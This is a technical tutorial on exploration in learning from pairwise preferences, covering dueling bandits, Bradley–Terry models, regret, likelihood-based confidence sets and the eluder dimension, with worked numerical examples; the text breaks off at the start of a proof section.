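# Exploration when learning from preferences: choosing what to compare, confidence sets for general function classes, and the value of richer feedback

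## Learning from comparisons instead of scores

In preference learning, a machine learning algorithm learns from judgments of the form "this one is better than that one" instead of from numerical scores. People often give such judgments more easily and reliably than scores. Somebody who has read two answers to the same question can usually say which was better, but would struggle to grade either out of a hundred. If the algorithm also chooses which two things people compare, it faces an exploration problem. Every comparison takes somebody's time, some reveal far more than others, and comparing two bad options may put both in front of a customer. The theory concerns how to choose the comparisons and how good the final choice is guaranteed to be after a given number of them.

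Research on learning from comparisons began with search engines. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) aimed to improve a search engine using its users' clicks. Clicks make poor scores because users tend to click on whatever is near the top of the page. But an engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results get more clicks. This is a fairly reliable sign of which method the user prefers. The paper named the task of learning from such comparisons the dueling bandits problem. In a bandit problem, the standard model of learning by trial, a learner repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms and sees what it pays. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2012) treated the case of a fixed list of K options, and *Preference-based Online Learning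 with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) surveyed later work in about a hundred pages.

Language-model developers now use the same kind of feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey this practice as a statistical problem of paired comparisons.

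### The protocol

Learning runs for T rounds, and each round t has three steps.

1. A context x_t arrives, such as a user's query or a prompt.
2. The learner offers two options, a_t and b_t. It may offer the same option twice.
3. One bit y_t comes back: 1 if the person preferred a_t, and 0 if the person preferred b_t.

The bit is noisy, so the same pair can produce different answers when it is compared again. The learner may use all earlier contexts, pairs and answers to pick the next pair. It never receives a score for either option, so, as Yue and colleagues stress, it cannot directly observe the loss from its choices.

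What counts as an option depends on the setting. For Yue and Joachims, it is a whole ranking method, and in language-model training it is a response. In *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the learner chooses two policies and runs each once, and a person compares the two resulting trajectories, which are the full sequences of states and actions. When we discuss one option in a pair, we call the other its reference option.

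*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced contexts to the problem. With contexts, the learner looks for a policy, a rule that picks an option for each context. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) uses a slightly different form, with a new set of options each round. Other papers leave contexts out, including *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026). The notation below omits the context when it is fixed.

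### How rewards produce answers

Most of the theory supposes that each option a has a hidden reward r(x, a) in context x, and that the rewards of the two options determine the odds of the answer. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual choice:

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps a reward difference of zero to a probability of one half, and it approaches 1 as the difference grows. If three responses have rewards r(a) = 2, r(b) = 1 and r(c) = 0, then a beats b with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, b beats c with the same probability, and a beats c with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881.

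The Plackett–Luce model extends this to more than two options. It builds a ranking from the top down. Each option takes first place with probability proportional to e^(reward), then second place is filled from the remaining options by the same rule, and so on. In the example, the weights of a, b and c are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, so a comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 ≈ 0.665. The full ranking a, b, c has probability 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.486. Bengs and colleagues note that the pairwise probabilities in this model agree with Bradley–Terry. In the example, three rankings put a ahead of b, namely a-b-c (0.486), a-c-b (0.179) and c-a-b (0.066), and their probabilities add up to 0.731, the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b.

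Rewards enter both models only through their differences. Adding 100 to every reward therefore leaves every probability unchanged; in Plackett–Luce, the factor e^100 cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction. No number of comparisons can distinguish rewards of 2, 1, 0 from 102, 101, 100. The unknown constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because people compare responses only within a prompt. A learner therefore cannot tell whether its best answer to one prompt is better than its best answer to another. This does not affect which policy is best, because the constant shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Liu and colleagues recommend fixing the constant by convention or reading the fitted rewards only as relative. Comparisons can reveal the scale of the rewards, since doubling them all would change the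 probability for a reward difference of 1 from σ(1) to σ(2).

Assuming a hidden reward also forces preferences to be transitive, and real ones may not be. Bengs and colleagues give a small example in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.6. No assignment of rewards to the three options can produce this cycle. Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If one user ranks the options a-b-c, another b-c-a and a third c-a-b, then two users out of three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. "Best" then needs a definition, and the literature has several. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. A Borda winner is an option with the highest probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly at random. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over options that beats or ties every option. The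 cycle in the first example has no Condorcet winner, but the lottery that gives each option probability one third is a von Neumann winner, since it beats any of them with probability (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.5. Dudík and colleagues show that a von Neumann winner always exists by treating the choice of options as a symmetric two-player game and applying von Neumann's minimax theorem. Under Bradley–Terry, the three definitions agree, because the option with the highest reward satisfies all of them. Later algorithms for cyclic preferences mostly aim to find one of these winners.

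### Function classes and realizability

A learner with ten options and no contexts could estimate each reward separately. To handle every possible prompt and response, it has to generalise, so it needs a function class, which is a set F of candidate reward functions. Realizability is the assumption that F contains the true reward function r*. Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume realizability and that every candidate takes values between −B and B. Some authors instead use a class of candidate preference probabilities, which allows cyclic preferences.

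In a linear class, each candidate has the form r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of d weights. The class can therefore express only what those features capture. The difference between the rewards of a and b is θ·(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)), so fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on differences of features. For a language model, φ might be the network's final internal representation of the prompt and response, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu and colleagues.

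Kernel classes are more flexible. A kernel measures the similarity between options, and each candidate function is a weighted combination of similarities to particular points, with a cap on its norm that keeps it from varying too much. A neural class contains all the functions that a given network can compute as its weights vary. Neural classes are closest to practice, where developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on comparisons. The theory of neural classes is less developed. The earlier neural analysis that Ben Yahmed and colleagues discuss applies to very wide networks, which behave almost like kernel methods.

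These results depend heavily on realizability, which can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose people like medium-length answers, so that answers of length 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 0, 1 and 0, and suppose the class contains only linear functions of length. Every such function has its maximum at one end or ties all three answers, so however many comparisons the learner collects, no candidate will rank the medium answer strictly above the other two. A larger class makes this failure less likely, but it also leaves more candidates for the data to rule out. How much more data that takes depends on the structure of the class.

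### Regret, and what it says about the returned policy

A learner that works with live users should do well while it learns. Regret measures how badly it falls short. Write a*_t for the best option in round t. The two main versions, in units of reward, are

average regret in round t = r(a*_t) − [r(a_t) + r(b_t)]/2,

weak regret in round t = r(a*_t) − max{r(a_t), r(b_t)}.

Total regret R_T is the sum of the regret over all T rounds. Weak regret suits cases where the user sees both options and takes the better one. Average regret counts the regret of both options. For the three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the weak and average regrets are as follows.

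| Pair offered | Chance that the first wins | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a and c | 0.881 | 1 | 0 |
| b and c | 0.731 | 1.5 | 1 |

Yue and colleagues define strong regret as the sum of the two losses, without halving it, whereas Bengs and colleagues define it as the larger of the two. Early papers also measured each loss in win probabilities, as the chance that the best option would beat the offered one, minus one half. When rewards are bounded, changing from one unit to the other changes regret by at most a constant factor. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that when their feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, regret in win probabilities is between about 0.13 and 0.5 times regret in rewards. A similar bound holds for any B, because the curve σ(z) − ½ starts at zero and bends downwards for positive z.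 Its ratio to z is therefore smallest at the largest possible gap, 2B, where it is roughly 1/(4B) once B is large. So if regret grows more slowly than T in one unit, it also does in the other.

Often the policy the learner returns at the end matters more than the learner's performance along the way. A policy's suboptimality gap is the expected difference, on a new context, between the reward of the best option and the reward of the option the policy picks. Dividing a bound on expected regret by T gives a bound on this gap, provided that the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

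The argument is short. What the learner would do in round t depends only on the answers from rounds 1 to t − 1. A fresh context would therefore cost it, in expectation, exactly what x_t cost it. Now build the returned policy like this: pick a round t uniformly from 1 to T, restore the learner to its state at the start of that round, show it the new context, and keep one of its two options by the toss of a fair coin. The coin gives each option half the weight, just as average regret does, and so

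expected suboptimality gap = (1/T) × (sum over t of the expected average regret in round t) = E[R_T]/T.

Suppose a theorem guarantees that R_T is at most 20√T. After 10,000 rounds the expected gap is at most 0.2, and after 40,000 it is at most 0.1. The method of Yue and Joachims has regret of order T^(3/4), so its gap shrinks like T^(−1/4), and halving the gap takes sixteen times as many rounds instead of four.

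This conversion doesn't work with weak regret alone. A learner that always offers a and c has zero weak regret, but the coin toss would return c half the time. The learner would still have to use the answers to work out which of the two to keep.

A good final policy doesn't imply low regret either, because a learner can compare many poor options before returning an excellent policy. Bengs and colleagues contrast regret with criteria that count only the number of comparisons, however bad the options. Those criteria seem better suited to a paid annotator, who loses little by reading two poor responses. Regret matters more for a search engine with real customers.

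### What changes when there are no scores

When a learner sees scores, each pull of the arm that currently looks best both earns reward and improves the estimate of that arm. Comparisons lack this advantage. An option compared with itself wins with probability one half whatever its reward, so the result carries no information. Yet, leaving ties aside, the best option paired with itself is the only pair with zero regret, averaged over the two options. If the runner-up trails the best option by Δ, every informative round has average regret of at least Δ/2, because at least one of its two options is not the best. The algorithm of Yue and colleagues therefore explores until it has settled on a winner, then compares that winner with itself in all remaining rounds.

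Saha explains why an ordinary bandit algorithm fails if it treats each pair as a single arm and each win by the first option as a payoff. The pair with the highest payoff is the best option against the worst, since the first option wins that contest most often. In the running example, the algorithm would settle on a against c, where a wins 88 percent of the time, and lose one unit of reward in every round. Its regret would grow in proportion to T, so its average regret per round would stay at 1 however long it ran.

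The choice of reference option also affects how informative each comparison is. Suppose the learner wants to know whether an option has reward 1 or 2. Against a reference option with known reward 1.5, the option wins with probability 0.378 if its reward is 1 and 0.622 if its reward is 2, so a modest number of comparisons will separate the two cases. Against a reference option with reward −6, the probabilities are 0.9991 and 0.9997, and the learner would need thousands of comparisons to tell them apart.

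Usually the reward of the reference option is also unknown, so how informative a comparison is depends on both options. Suppose only two candidate reward functions remain. The first gives a, b and c the rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 1, 0 and 2, so the best option is a under the first and c under the second. Both put a one unit above b, so a beats b with probability 0.731 under either candidate, and a learner that compared only a and b could never tell which was true. But a beats c with probability 0.881 under the first candidate and 0.269 under the second. Five straight wins for a over c would multiply the odds of the first candidate against the second by nearly 380.

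## Confidence sets over preference models

In the last example, five wins for a over c raised the likelihood of one candidate reward function relative to the other by a factor of nearly 380. A learner with a large function class has to track the relative likelihoods of all its candidates, and it needs a rule for when to discard one. The candidates that remain form its confidence set.

### The log loss

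Under candidate r, the first option a beats the second option b with probability p_r = σ(r(a) − r(b)). The log loss of r on one answer is −log p_r if the first option won and −log(1 − p_r) if it lost. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats if the first option wins and 2.303 nats if it loses, while a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats either way.

Let L_t(r) be the total loss of r over the first t answers. This total is minus the logarithm of the probability that r gave to the whole sequence of answers, so the candidate with the smallest total is the maximum-likelihood fit, r̂_t. The confidence set contains every candidate whose total loss is within β of the best:

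F_t = { r in F : L_t(r) ≤ L_t(r̂_t) + β }.

In the two-candidate example, each win for a over c adds 0.127 nats to the first candidate's log loss and 1.313 to the second's, so the gap grows by 1.186 per win. With β = 3.7, the learner drops the second candidate after four straight wins. A smaller β would let it decide sooner, but a short run of unlucky outcomes could remove the true function.

### How large β has to be

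Take one fixed candidate r and compare it with the true function r*. Their likelihood ratio after t answers is

M_t = exp(L_t(r*) − L_t(r)).

Each new answer multiplies M_t by p_r/p* if the first option wins and by (1 − p_r)/(1 − p*) if it loses, where p* is the true probability of a win. The expected factor is therefore

p* · (p_r/p*) + (1 − p*) · (1 − p_r)/(1 − p*) = p_r + (1 − p_r) = 1.

So M_t starts at 1, never goes below zero, and on average stays where it is, which makes it a nonnegative martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding 20 coins, however long the game lasts.

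With N candidates, apply the inequality to each at level δ/N and add up the failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's loss ever falls below that of r* by log(N/δ) or more. The best fit r̂_t is one of the candidates, so r* stays in F_t at all times if

β = log(N/δ).

Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) give this derivation for finite classes in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) traces the underlying result to Ville in 1939, Wald in 1945 and Robbins in 1970. The result suits active learning because the calculation holds for any pair the learner offers. The learner may choose pairs based on all earlier answers and stop at any time.

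The log N is needed because r̂_t is chosen after seeing the answers. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the class also contains candidates predicting 0.9 and 0.1. Whichever option wins the first comparison, one of these two candidates then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 against the truth. The ratio for the best fit therefore has mean 1.8 instead of 1, so Ville's inequality does not apply to it directly.

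For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, β = log(20,000) ≈ 9.9. A million candidates would raise it only to 16.8.

How quickly the learner drops a wrong candidate depends on how much extra loss the candidate incurs per comparison. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, point out that the expected excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted answer probabilities. If a truly beats b with probability 0.7 and a rival predicts 0.5, the excess is

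0.7 · log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats,

and the rival should go after about 9.9/0.082 ≈ 120 comparisons. Luck matters a good deal here. After 120 comparisons the accumulated excess has a standard deviation of about 4.2 nats, so the rival might easily last 50 comparisons more or fewer.

Zhang and colleagues also relate this excess to errors in reward. It equals ½σ′(ξ) times the squared error in the reward difference, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and ξ lies between the true and predicted differences. In the example, the true difference is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 and the rival model's is 0, so a slope of 0.229 gives an excess of 0.082. The slope is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when one option almost always wins, so the learner is slow to rule out models using such pairs.

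### From finite to infinite classes

A linear class contains infinitely many functions, so log N is infinite, but many of these functions make almost identical predictions. The union bound can therefore run over a finite list of candidates, chosen so that every function in the class has a neighbour on the list whose loss on any single answer differs from its own by at most 1/T. The size of the smallest such list, N_T, is a covering number. Over T rounds, the total losses of a function and its neighbour differ by at most 1, which gives β = log(N_T/δ) + 1.

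Zhang and colleagues work out the linear case, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most B. Moving the weights by a distance η changes the loss on one comparison by at most 4η, so balls of radius 1/(4T) are small enough to cover the set of weight vectors. In d dimensions, this takes at most (1 + 8BT)^d balls. With d = 10, B = 1 and T = 10,000, log N_T is at most 113, and β is about 117 for δ = 0.05. Doubling T adds about 7 to β.

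Published algorithms often use a larger radius. That of Ben Yahmed and colleagues is

β_t = 5/2 + 60(2B + 1) · log( N_T · (e + log(1 + t)) / δ ).

This β contains the same logarithm of the covering number, but its constant is large. With B = 1, a covering number of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the rival model that predicted 0.5 would stay in the confidence set for about 27,000 comparisons instead of 120. The constant doesn't affect the rate at which regret grows with T, but an algorithm run with this β would take a long time to rule anything out.

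The constant comes from a more general theorem in *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), which allows costs anywhere between 0 and 1 and assumes only that the class contains the true average cost. That setting has no likelihood, so the theorem instead requires that the excess loss be bounded and that its variance be at most a constant times its mean. For a one-bit answer, the average determines the whole distribution, so the likelihood argument applies and the smaller radius is enough to keep r* in the set. But the theorem also provides a bound that regret proofs need: with high probability, every candidate in the set has total *expected* excess loss of at most 4β on the pairs compared so far. These candidates must therefore be nearly right about the pairs themselves, as well as fitting the answers observed.

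Kirschner and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the union bound. Before each answer arrives, a forecaster, which can use any method, states a probability for it. The ratio of the forecaster's likelihood to the true model's is then a martingale by the calculation above, because each forecast is fixed before the answer it is scored on. The learner keeps the candidates whose loss is at most log(1/δ) above the forecaster's, so good forecasts make the set small. A Bayesian forecaster that starts with equal weight on N candidates has a loss at most log N nats above that of the best-fitting candidate, so its set is never larger than the one from the union bound. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) adds weights that discount individual rounds, which can limit the effect of poor early forecasts, and proves that the guarantee still holds.

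For logistic regression in d dimensions, Kirschner and colleagues combine this idea with a known bound on forecasting loss to obtain β = log(1/δ) + 10d · log(e + St/(2d)), where S bounds the length of the weight vector. In the ten-dimensional example, β is about 625 after 10,000 comparisons. This is larger than the 117 from the covering argument, but it holds for every t without a horizon fixed in advance.

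### Measuring uncertainty on pairs

The learner also needs to know what the surviving candidates still disagree about. Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure this with the pair width, the largest disagreement within the set about the reward difference between two options:

ω_t(a, b) = max over r, r′ in F_t of [r(a) − r(b)] − [r′(a) − r′(b)].

In the earlier example, the two candidates assign rewards 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 2 to a, b and c. The difference between a and b is 1 under both, so ω(a, b) is 0. The difference between a and c is 2 under the first and −1 under the second, so ω(a, c) is 3. An option paired with itself always has width zero.

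Uncertainty about each option's reward would be a poor guide to which pair to compare. Comparisons never reveal the constant common to all rewards, and fixing it, say by setting r(c) = 0, does not solve the problem. If the learner has compared a with b thousands of times but neither with c, the rewards of a and b both remain very uncertain, even though their difference is almost known. A rule that added the two uncertainties would keep choosing this pair. The pair width is small for a and b but large for a and c, so selection rules such as MaxMinLCB, covered in a later section, use uncertainty about pairs.

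The width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a has beaten b in 700 of 1,000 comparisons and β = 9.9, the reward difference under every surviving candidate is within about 0.3 of 0.847, so the pair's width is about 0.6. After 4,000 comparisons with the same win rate, the width would be about 0.3.

### Log loss against squared loss

Earlier theory for general function classes mostly used squared loss. These methods fit the answers by least squares and keep the functions whose predictions on past queries are close to the fit in total squared distance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses 8 log(N/δ) as the squared radius for a finite class, which is about 79 in the running example. A function whose predictions are wrong by 0.2 adds 0.04 to its total with each comparison, so it would stay in the set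 for about 2,000 comparisons.

Most of that gap comes from loose constants. Kirschner and colleagues show that squared loss also gives a valid confidence set if the learner models the noise as Gaussian and the real noise has tails no heavier than that Gaussian's. For one-bit answers, a Gaussian with standard deviation ½ meets this condition. The loss becomes 2(y − p)², the radius is again log(N/δ), and the rival's expected excess loss is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 nats per comparison. The learner rules out the rival after about 124 comparisons, compared with 120 under log loss.

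The two losses behave differently when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.99 and a rival model predicts 0.95. The rival's excess log loss is 0.0247 nats per comparison, enough to rule it out after about 400 comparisons. Its excess squared loss is only 0.0032, so ruling it out takes about 3,100. The squared-loss set is built as if every answer were as noisy as a coin toss, whereas log loss accounts for answers at 0.99 being quite predictable. Bakhtiari and colleagues express the difference as a condition. For log loss, (p − q)²/(p + q) is at most twice the expected excess loss of predicting q when the truth is p. Squared loss satisfies no such inequality with any constant, because the inequality fails as p and q both approach zero.

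Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, compared four confidence sets using the same optimistic selection rule. They ran each on the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks, for 2,000 rounds and 20 random seeds. The feedback was a yes or no about a single option, which is simpler than a comparison. Their logistic set had the lowest regret. A set from kernel least squares came closest, though its regret grew linearly in the early rounds, and a set that ignored similarities between options learned more slowly. These results support log loss, but they are only indirect evidence about comparisons because the feedback was on single options.

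### Linear, kernel and neural classes

Finding the widest disagreement over an arbitrary set of functions can be very hard. For some classes there is a formula.

With linear rewards r(a) = θ·φ(a), each comparison depends on the feature difference z = φ(a) − φ(b). Ben Yahmed and colleagues enclose the log-loss set in an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ 2(1 + 2B)β, where H = Σ σ′(θ̂·z_s) z_s z_sᵀ.

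The pair width is then at most 2√(2(1 + 2B)β) · √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The matrix H adds up the directions of the learner's past comparisons, weighting each by the slope of the logistic function there. Older methods leave out the slopes and have to allow for the smallest slope anywhere, which introduces a factor of κ, the largest value of 1/σ′, which is about e^(2B).

Suppose three options have separate rewards, and the learner has compared a with b 100 times and b with c 100 times, with nearly even results, so that every slope is about ¼. Then zᵀH⁻¹z is about 0.04 for a and b and 0.08 for a and c. The width for a and c is only about 1.4 times that for a and b, although the learner has never compared a with c directly. The comparisons cannot detect a shift that raises all three rewards equally, but such a shift leaves the differences between rewards unchanged.

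An ellipsoid is symmetric, but the log-loss set may not be. If a beats b in 100 out of 100 comparisons, with β = 9.9 and rewards between −5 and 5, the set contains reward differences between a and b from about 2.3 up to the limit of 10. The comparisons rule out a small difference but give almost no information about how large it is. A method that searches the log-loss set directly can use this asymmetry, which the ellipsoid doesn't preserve.

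Kernel classes need a measure of similarity between pairs. Pásztor and colleagues build one, the dueling kernel, from the ordinary kernel k:

k_D((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′).

If k(a, a) = 1 for every option, the similarity of a pair with itself is 2 − 2k(a, b). This is 0.2 for two options with similarity 0.9 and 2 for two unrelated options, so the learner starts out less uncertain about the difference between similar options. Pásztor and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition that fixes the unknown constant, every reward function in the original class corresponds to exactly one difference function in the new class, with the same norm. Learning from comparisons then becomes ordinary kernel logistic regression with pairs as inputs. The fitted function is a weighted sum of similarities to past pairs, with one weight per comparison.

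The resulting confidence sequence is an interval for every pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all pairs and all rounds at once, the fitted win probability is within c_t · s_t(a, b) of the true one, where

s_t(a, b)² = k_D(z, z) − k_t(z)ᵀ(K_t + λκI)⁻¹k_t(z).

Here z is the pair (a, b), k_t(z) lists its similarities to past pairs, K_t contains the similarities among past pairs, and λ is the strength of the norm penalty. The multiplier c_t grows with √(γ_t + log(1/δ)), where γ_t, the information gain, is a log-determinant that replaces the log covering number. For the commonly used Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5 on a two-dimensional domain, γ_t grows roughly like t^(2/7).

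The κ in this formula treats every past answer as if it came from the flattest part of the logistic curve. Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace it with the estimated slope at each past pair, as in the linear case, so a very uneven pair no longer determines the slope used for all the others. Pásztor and colleagues criticise the likelihood-based sets of a concurrent paper as too wide, and that paper's regret bound is looser than theirs by a factor of T^(1/4). This looseness is not inherent in likelihood-based sets, since the radius of the set used by Ben Yahmed and colleagues grows only with the log covering number.

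A similar formula holds for neural networks, but only under extreme conditions. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2025) train a network on the log loss, with a penalty for moving its weights away from their initial values. If the network is wide enough, its output changes almost linearly with its weights during this training. The gradient of the output at the initial weights can therefore serve as a feature vector, and the width for a pair is an ellipsoid width for the difference between the two options' gradients. Verma and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted reward difference is at most this width times a multiplier, plus a term for the network's departure from linearity. The multiplier depends on an effective dimension, which is again a log-determinant. This dimension is larger than it would be with direct scores because it counts every pair of options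 in every round.

The departure term shrinks only as m^(−1/6), up to logarithms, where m is the number of units per layer, and it grows as t^(4/3). To make it as small as 1/T, with everything else held fixed, m must be of order T¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ for 100 comparisons. The theorem also assumes finitely many options and that no input's features are redundant given the others. For networks of ordinary size, the formula is a reasonable heuristic for where a model is uncertain, but the coverage guarantee does not apply.

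### When the true function is missing

The martingale calculation relies on realizability to cancel p* against the true probability of a win. If no candidate predicts that probability, the two don't cancel, and the confidence set can shrink around a wrong model.

In the earlier example of answer length, answers of length 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the class contains only linear functions θ × length. A learner that compares length 2 with length 1 a thousand times finds that the longer answer wins 73 percent of the time, and with β = 9.9 it keeps only values of θ between about 0.7 and 1.3. All of these values predict that length 3 beats length 2 at least two times in three, but it actually wins 27 percent of the time. The pair width does not reveal this error, because both pairs have the same feature difference and therefore the same width. If the learner had compared lengths 2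 and 3 instead, it would have been just as confident that shorter answers are better.

The set F_t always contains the best fit, so it never becomes empty, but the forecaster version can, which gives a test of whether the class is wrong. Suppose the learner makes a thousand comparisons of one pair, then a thousand of the other. A forecaster that refits to recent answers will lose about 0.58 nats per comparison in both phases, apart from a short adjustment at the switch. The best single candidate, θ ≈ 0, loses 0.69. Over 2,000 comparisons the gap is roughly 220 nats, far above the threshold log(1/δ) ≈ 3, so every candidate drops out. If the class contained the truth, this would happen with probability at most δ, so an empty set is strong evidence that the class is wrong.

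In the experiment on the Ackley function, Pásztor and colleagues also ran a method that assumed a linear reward. Its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, which they attribute to using the wrong class of reward functions. A richer class helps with this, but realizability, as Kirschner and colleagues define it, also requires that the answer to a given pair have the same distribution whatever came before. An annotator who grows tired, or who changes standards after seeing better responses, breaks that assumption even if the class contains every possible reward function.

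Kirschner and colleagues extend their guarantees to misspecified models when the class of answer distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. Bradley–Terry classes are usually not convex. For example, if half the users follow one reward function and half follow another, the pooled win probabilities generally match no single reward function. Such mixtures are common when many annotators supply the comparisons.

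## How the eluder dimension turns confidence sets into guarantees

A learner can do badly even if its confidence set always contains the true reward function, because it may keep choosing pairs on which the functions in the set disagree. A proof of low regret therefore has to show that the pair width ω_t(a_t, b_t) shrinks on the pairs the learner compares.

The number of candidates does not determine how fast this happens. Suppose one option has a known reward of 0, and the learner compares 1,000 other options with it. At most one of the others has reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. The class then has 1,001 candidates, and β is only log(1,001/0.05) ≈ 9.9. But finding out that one option has reward 0 does not help the learner choose among the other 999. Ruling out each option takes about 80 comparisons, so the whole search could take about 80,000.

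Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, use a noiseless version of this class to separate searching from predicting. Always predicting a reward of 0 would work well for a random option, without any learning. The VC dimension, a standard measure of how many examples prediction needs, is 1 for their class however many options there are. They introduced the eluder dimension to measure how hard the search is. The name comes from their image of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The dimension is the number of statements she can make before they know her position.

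### The definition

Write z for a pair (a, b), and Δ_r(z) = r(a) − r(b) for its reward difference under candidate r. Fix a scale α > 0. A pair z is α-independent of the earlier pairs z_1, …, z_n if the class contains two candidates r and r′ with

√( Σ_i (Δ_r(z_i) − Δ_r′(z_i))² ) ≤ α, but Δ_r(z) − Δ_r′(z) > α.

If two candidates in the class nearly agree on every pair compared so far but differ noticeably on a new pair z, the earlier answers cannot settle the comparison at z. If the class contains no two such candidates, z is α-dependent on the earlier pairs.

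The eluder dimension d_E(α) is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for some single scale α′ ≥ α, every pair is α′-independent of those before it. Allowing larger scales ensures that the dimension never increases as α increases, a property we use in the proof below.

Russo and Van Roy defined the eluder dimension for single options with scores, but the same definition works for pairs. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant that compares each candidate only with the true function. This variant is never larger than the original, and with N candidates it is at most N − 1, while the original can reach N(N − 1)/2.

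### Small classes

The two candidates from earlier sections give a, b and c the rewards 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 2. Their reward differences match on the pair (a, b) but are 3 apart on (a, c) and (b, c). At any scale below 3, the learner can be surprised once, by (a, c) or (b, c). After that, the candidates are too far apart on a past pair for any later pair to count as a surprise, so the dimension is 1.

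In the search among 1,000 options, each comparison with the known option is independent of all the earlier ones, because the candidate in which option k is the good one and the candidate in which no option is good differ only on comparisons that involve option k. The dimension is therefore 1,000.

The dimension also depends on the tolerance α. Suppose a, b and c have unrelated rewards, and the learner has compared a with b and b with c. If it knew both reward differences exactly, it could add them to get the difference between a and c. But two candidates may disagree by 0.7α on each of the first two pairs, which keeps them within the tolerance, and still disagree by 1.4α on (a, c). Each of the three pairs is therefore independent of the pairs before it, so the dimension is 3 at small scales, even though two numbers describe all the reward differences.

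### Linear classes

With linear rewards, a pair is represented by its feature difference z, and its reward difference is Δ_r(z) = θ·z. If the learner needed exact agreement, the eluder dimension would be the ordinary dimension d, the length of the longest sequence of linearly independent vectors. Allowing agreement within a tolerance adds a logarithmic factor, which Li and colleagues prove by tracking a determinant.

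Let the weight vectors have length at most S and the feature differences length at most L. Suppose z_1, …, z_m are each α-independent of their predecessors, and define

V_i = λI + Σ_{j<i} z_j z_jᵀ, with λ = α²/(4S²).

If pair i is independent of the earlier pairs, some difference of weights w satisfies w·z_i > α even though the sum of (w·z_j)² over the earlier pairs is at most α². Since w has length at most 2S, wᵀV_i w is at most 2α², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives z_iᵀV_i⁻¹z_i > ½. Adding z_i z_iᵀ to V_i multiplies its determinant by 1 + z_iᵀV_i⁻¹z_i, so each independent pair multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2.

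The determinant cannot keep growing at that rate, because the trace of the matrix increases by at most L² per pair. Combining the two facts gives

(3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + (m/d) · 4S²L²/α².

The left side grows exponentially in m/d and the right side only linearly, so m is at most of order d log(SL/α). With ten features, S = 1, L = 2 and α = 0.1, the inequality allows at most 262 pairs. Halving α raises the limit to 300.

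The logarithm is necessary. Suppose there is one feature, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the tolerance α is 0.1. The learner tries feature differences of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, in that order. At each pair, θ = 0 predicts no reward difference, while another allowed θ predicts 0.12 but stays within the tolerance on all the earlier pairs. For the last pair, that θ is 0.12, which predicts only 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06 on the earlier ones. Each pair is twice as sensitive to θ as the one before, so the learner can be surprised four times even though only one number is unknown. Li and colleagues repeat this construction along every feature to get a lower bound of order d log(1/α).

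### Adding up the widths

Suppose that any two candidates in the confidence set have total squared disagreement of at most G on the pairs compared so far:

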